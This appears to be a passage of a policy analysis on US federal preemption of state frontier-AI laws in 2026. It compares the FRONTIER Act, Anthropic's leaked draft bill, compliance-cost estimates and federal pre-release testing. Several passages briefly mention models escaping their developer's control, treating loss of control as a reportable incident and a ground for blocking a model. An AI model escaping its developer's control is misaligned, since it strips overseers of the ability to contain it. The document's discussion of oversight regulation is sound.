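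In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting children.

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. It would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

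In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that its preemption clause made it harmful overall. Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of its label. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law on chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock would have accepted simply replacing the three state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones.

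The next version, the FRONTIER Act, came closer to that exchange. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for independent audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" could mean that those laws would stay in force but states could not add to them, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, takes the bill to displace them.

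Congress had passed no such law by early December. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that month. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of AI rules.

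### How large is the patchwork?

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. Only two state laws from that year, California's and New York's, aim to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models, and Illinois added a third in 2026. The others cover areas such as hiring, chatbots and deepfakes. Bullock's examples include a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, an Idaho law on chatbot safety, and a Colorado law that replaced stricter rules on algorithmic bias.

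"Dozens of different legal regimes" is therefore a fair description for a company that sells many kinds of AI product in every state. On catastrophic risk, however, a frontier developer faces three state laws, which share most of their wording. OpenAI and Google must also follow the chatbot laws because they sell chatbots, but staff who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon have little to do with most of the work those laws require.

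The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the other laws in place, since it preserves general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for minors. The rules it would remove are already the easiest to map.

But that part may grow. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that California's governor has signed a bill requiring the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Bullock worries less about losing existing laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and harder to deny. Preemption would save developers the work of complying with these future laws but also deprive the public of whatever protection they offered.

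### What the state laws cost

Few people have estimated how much work companies must do to comply with the frontier laws. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked several AI models how long a company would need to comply with the original RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years.

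At 2,000 working hours a year, the first-year range equals 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees. The four leading developers in Olson's count have about 2,750 staff each. If an hour costs $200 (an invented rate), the law would cost $214,000 to $562,000 in its first year, at most 0.11% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. At the top of the range, the work for three states would take about four people if a developer did it separately for each state, and fewer if it reused its documents.

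These estimates are only language models' guesses, and the highest is nearly three times the lowest. They also concern a version of the law that New York later rewrote, and they leave out auditors' fees in Illinois. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to matter much to a company the size of OpenAI. The work could still matter to a safety team, because xAI, for example, reportedly has two or three safety staff, and four people's work would overwhelm them if the company hired nobody else. California's law is already in force, so developers could now replace the guesses with records of the hours they spent complying with it.

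Cost estimates for some other AI rules are much larger. A 2024 assessment for California's privacy agency put the first-year cost of draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits at about $3.5 billion across some 52,000 businesses, or about $67,000 each. The agency later narrowed the rules. Because most of these businesses will never train a frontier model, the estimate provides almost no evidence about the burden on Anthropic's safety researchers, though it may be a good argument for simpler privacy rules.

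### Ceiling, floor and recognition

A federal ceiling bars states from adding stricter rules on the same subject. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as federal health privacy rules do. Under recognition, each government keeps its own law but accepts compliance with another's, which is close to what ONCD calls reciprocity.

California's SB 53 already allows developers to meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard instead. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer must declare to the office that it intends to follow the designated standard. It then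 complies with California's section on incidents as long as it meets that standard, and violates California's law if it doesn't.

Guidance documents qualify under this provision, so it could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable against any developer that chose to rely on it. But the provision covers only incident reporting, so California would still require the developer to provide a safety framework and reports on new models. The developer would avoid filing a second incident report and, more usefully, deciding a second time whether an event counts as an incident.

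The earlier invented example can show how much each design might save. Each rulebook again has 50 requirements, and the costs for evidence and mapping are the same. Suppose the EU and three states share 35 requirements. The EU has 15 of its own, the states share another 13, and each state has two of its own. A new federal law contains the 48 requirements common to the states and two new ones. Under recognition, each state accepts compliance with the federal law as satisfying those 48 and enforces only its own two.

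| | Distinct requirements | Clauses to map | Compliance work | State requirements lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 69 | 200 | 8.9 person-years | None |
| Federal ceiling | 65 | 100 | 7.5 person-years | 6 |
| Recognition | 71 | 106 | 8.2 person-years | None |
| Federal floor | 71 | 250 | 9.6 person-years | None |

The ceiling saves 1.4 person-years, but nearly half of that comes from dropping the six requirements that only one state had. Recognition saves the rest and keeps those requirements. The floor adds work because the developer has to map a fifth rulebook, although states might repeal whatever the federal law duplicated. If researchers do a tenth of compliance work, as in the earlier example, even the ceiling frees only about seven weeks of one researcher's time each year. The savings would be larger if many more states passed laws that differed from each other.

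Whether losing the six requirements matters depends on what they are. Dropping a requirement that a notice use an unusual font size would be no loss, but the six could include Illinois's requirement for an independent audit.

The FRONTIER Act would replace Illinois's audit with stronger requirements. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also need a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Illinois requires only the compliance audit, and Bullock points out that the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, who may therefore compete to be the least troublesome to the companies that pay them.

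The federal bill is also stricter about reporting incidents. It counts loss of control as a reportable incident, so the developer in the hospital example would have to tell the Commerce Department about the escaped model even if nobody was hurt.

Even a good federal law that sets a ceiling on state rules can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt more developers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress might have to change the law to cover them. A ceiling could also leave a gap if it displaced state law before the federal rules were ready. The bill allows 180 days to write three sets of rules, and that work could run late, as the EU's technical standards did.

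Recognition has a different weakness, familiar from bank supervision. A lenient authority's approval counts as much as a strict one's. California's equivalence test offers some protection, but it compares the written standards, not how well authorities enforce them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The dispute over a leaked bill shows how much the contents of a federal ceiling matter. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of the bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The table compares the draft with the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

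| | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on state frontier laws | None | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incidents | Displaces rules on the same subjects, and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Registered evaluators who certify themselves |
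| Stopping a dangerous model | No specific power | Commerce Secretary can order it, subject to review | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Stronger standards later | State legislatures; New York's regulator can also write rules | Commerce Department can set minimum requirements | Only Congress can set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leaked bill would let a court block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, met California's thresholds for a catastrophe, and involved a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators could be paid by the company they were checking, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

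Safety advocates thought this made dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also criticises the draft as too rigid, because only Congress could strengthen the rules once state laws were gone. But Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

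Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino defending a role for the courts as protection against abuse, but agreeing that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds taken from California, and promised that Anthropic would revise the preemption clause to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

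Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was unconvinced. He argues that because some disasters are irreversible, the government must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. That would make mistaken or politically motivated orders more damaging, a danger Mowshowitz takes seriously. Under the FRONTIER Act's compromise, an initial order expires after 45 days and the developer can demand a quick hearing. On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not read the text, acknowledged mistakes and said that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

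Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on the same three subjects, so they would probably save developers a similar amount of mapping. The critics objected mainly to what Anthropic would replace those rules with. If Anthropic's draft let states set standards for evaluators, as Cimino suggested, it would be closer to a floor on that subject. Illinois could then keep its audits, and developers would still have some of the work of dealing with a separate state regime.

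### Federal testing without a statute

While Congress debated a single rule, the White House added another framework by executive order in June 2026. Under it, developers can voluntarily share models with the government before release so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. According to a Lawfare article of October 2026, the government can have access for up to 30 days, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

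On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it had to withdraw the model for everyone until July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Bullock and the Lawfare article both describe the outcome as licensing in practice. After seeing a competitor lose its best product for weeks, a developer will not treat an invitation to share its next model as entirely optional.

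A compliance officer cannot map this arrangement to other rules without knowing what officials require. IAPP reports that more than two dozen advocates asked the White House for more openness about the framework, but The Information found in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Developers therefore can't tell which of their existing tests would satisfy the US government, and they can't prepare one set of evidence for both the US and the EU.

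Government specialists who test whether a model can be used for cyberattacks are still doing substantive safety work, and they may know about threats that a company's own testers do not. The arrangement may reduce risk more than a fourth state transparency law would, even though it is much harder to plan for.

A federal statute might not replace export controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, but they could argue that an export control rests on other grounds. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Under either bill, a developer could comply with the single national rule and still have to withdraw its model.
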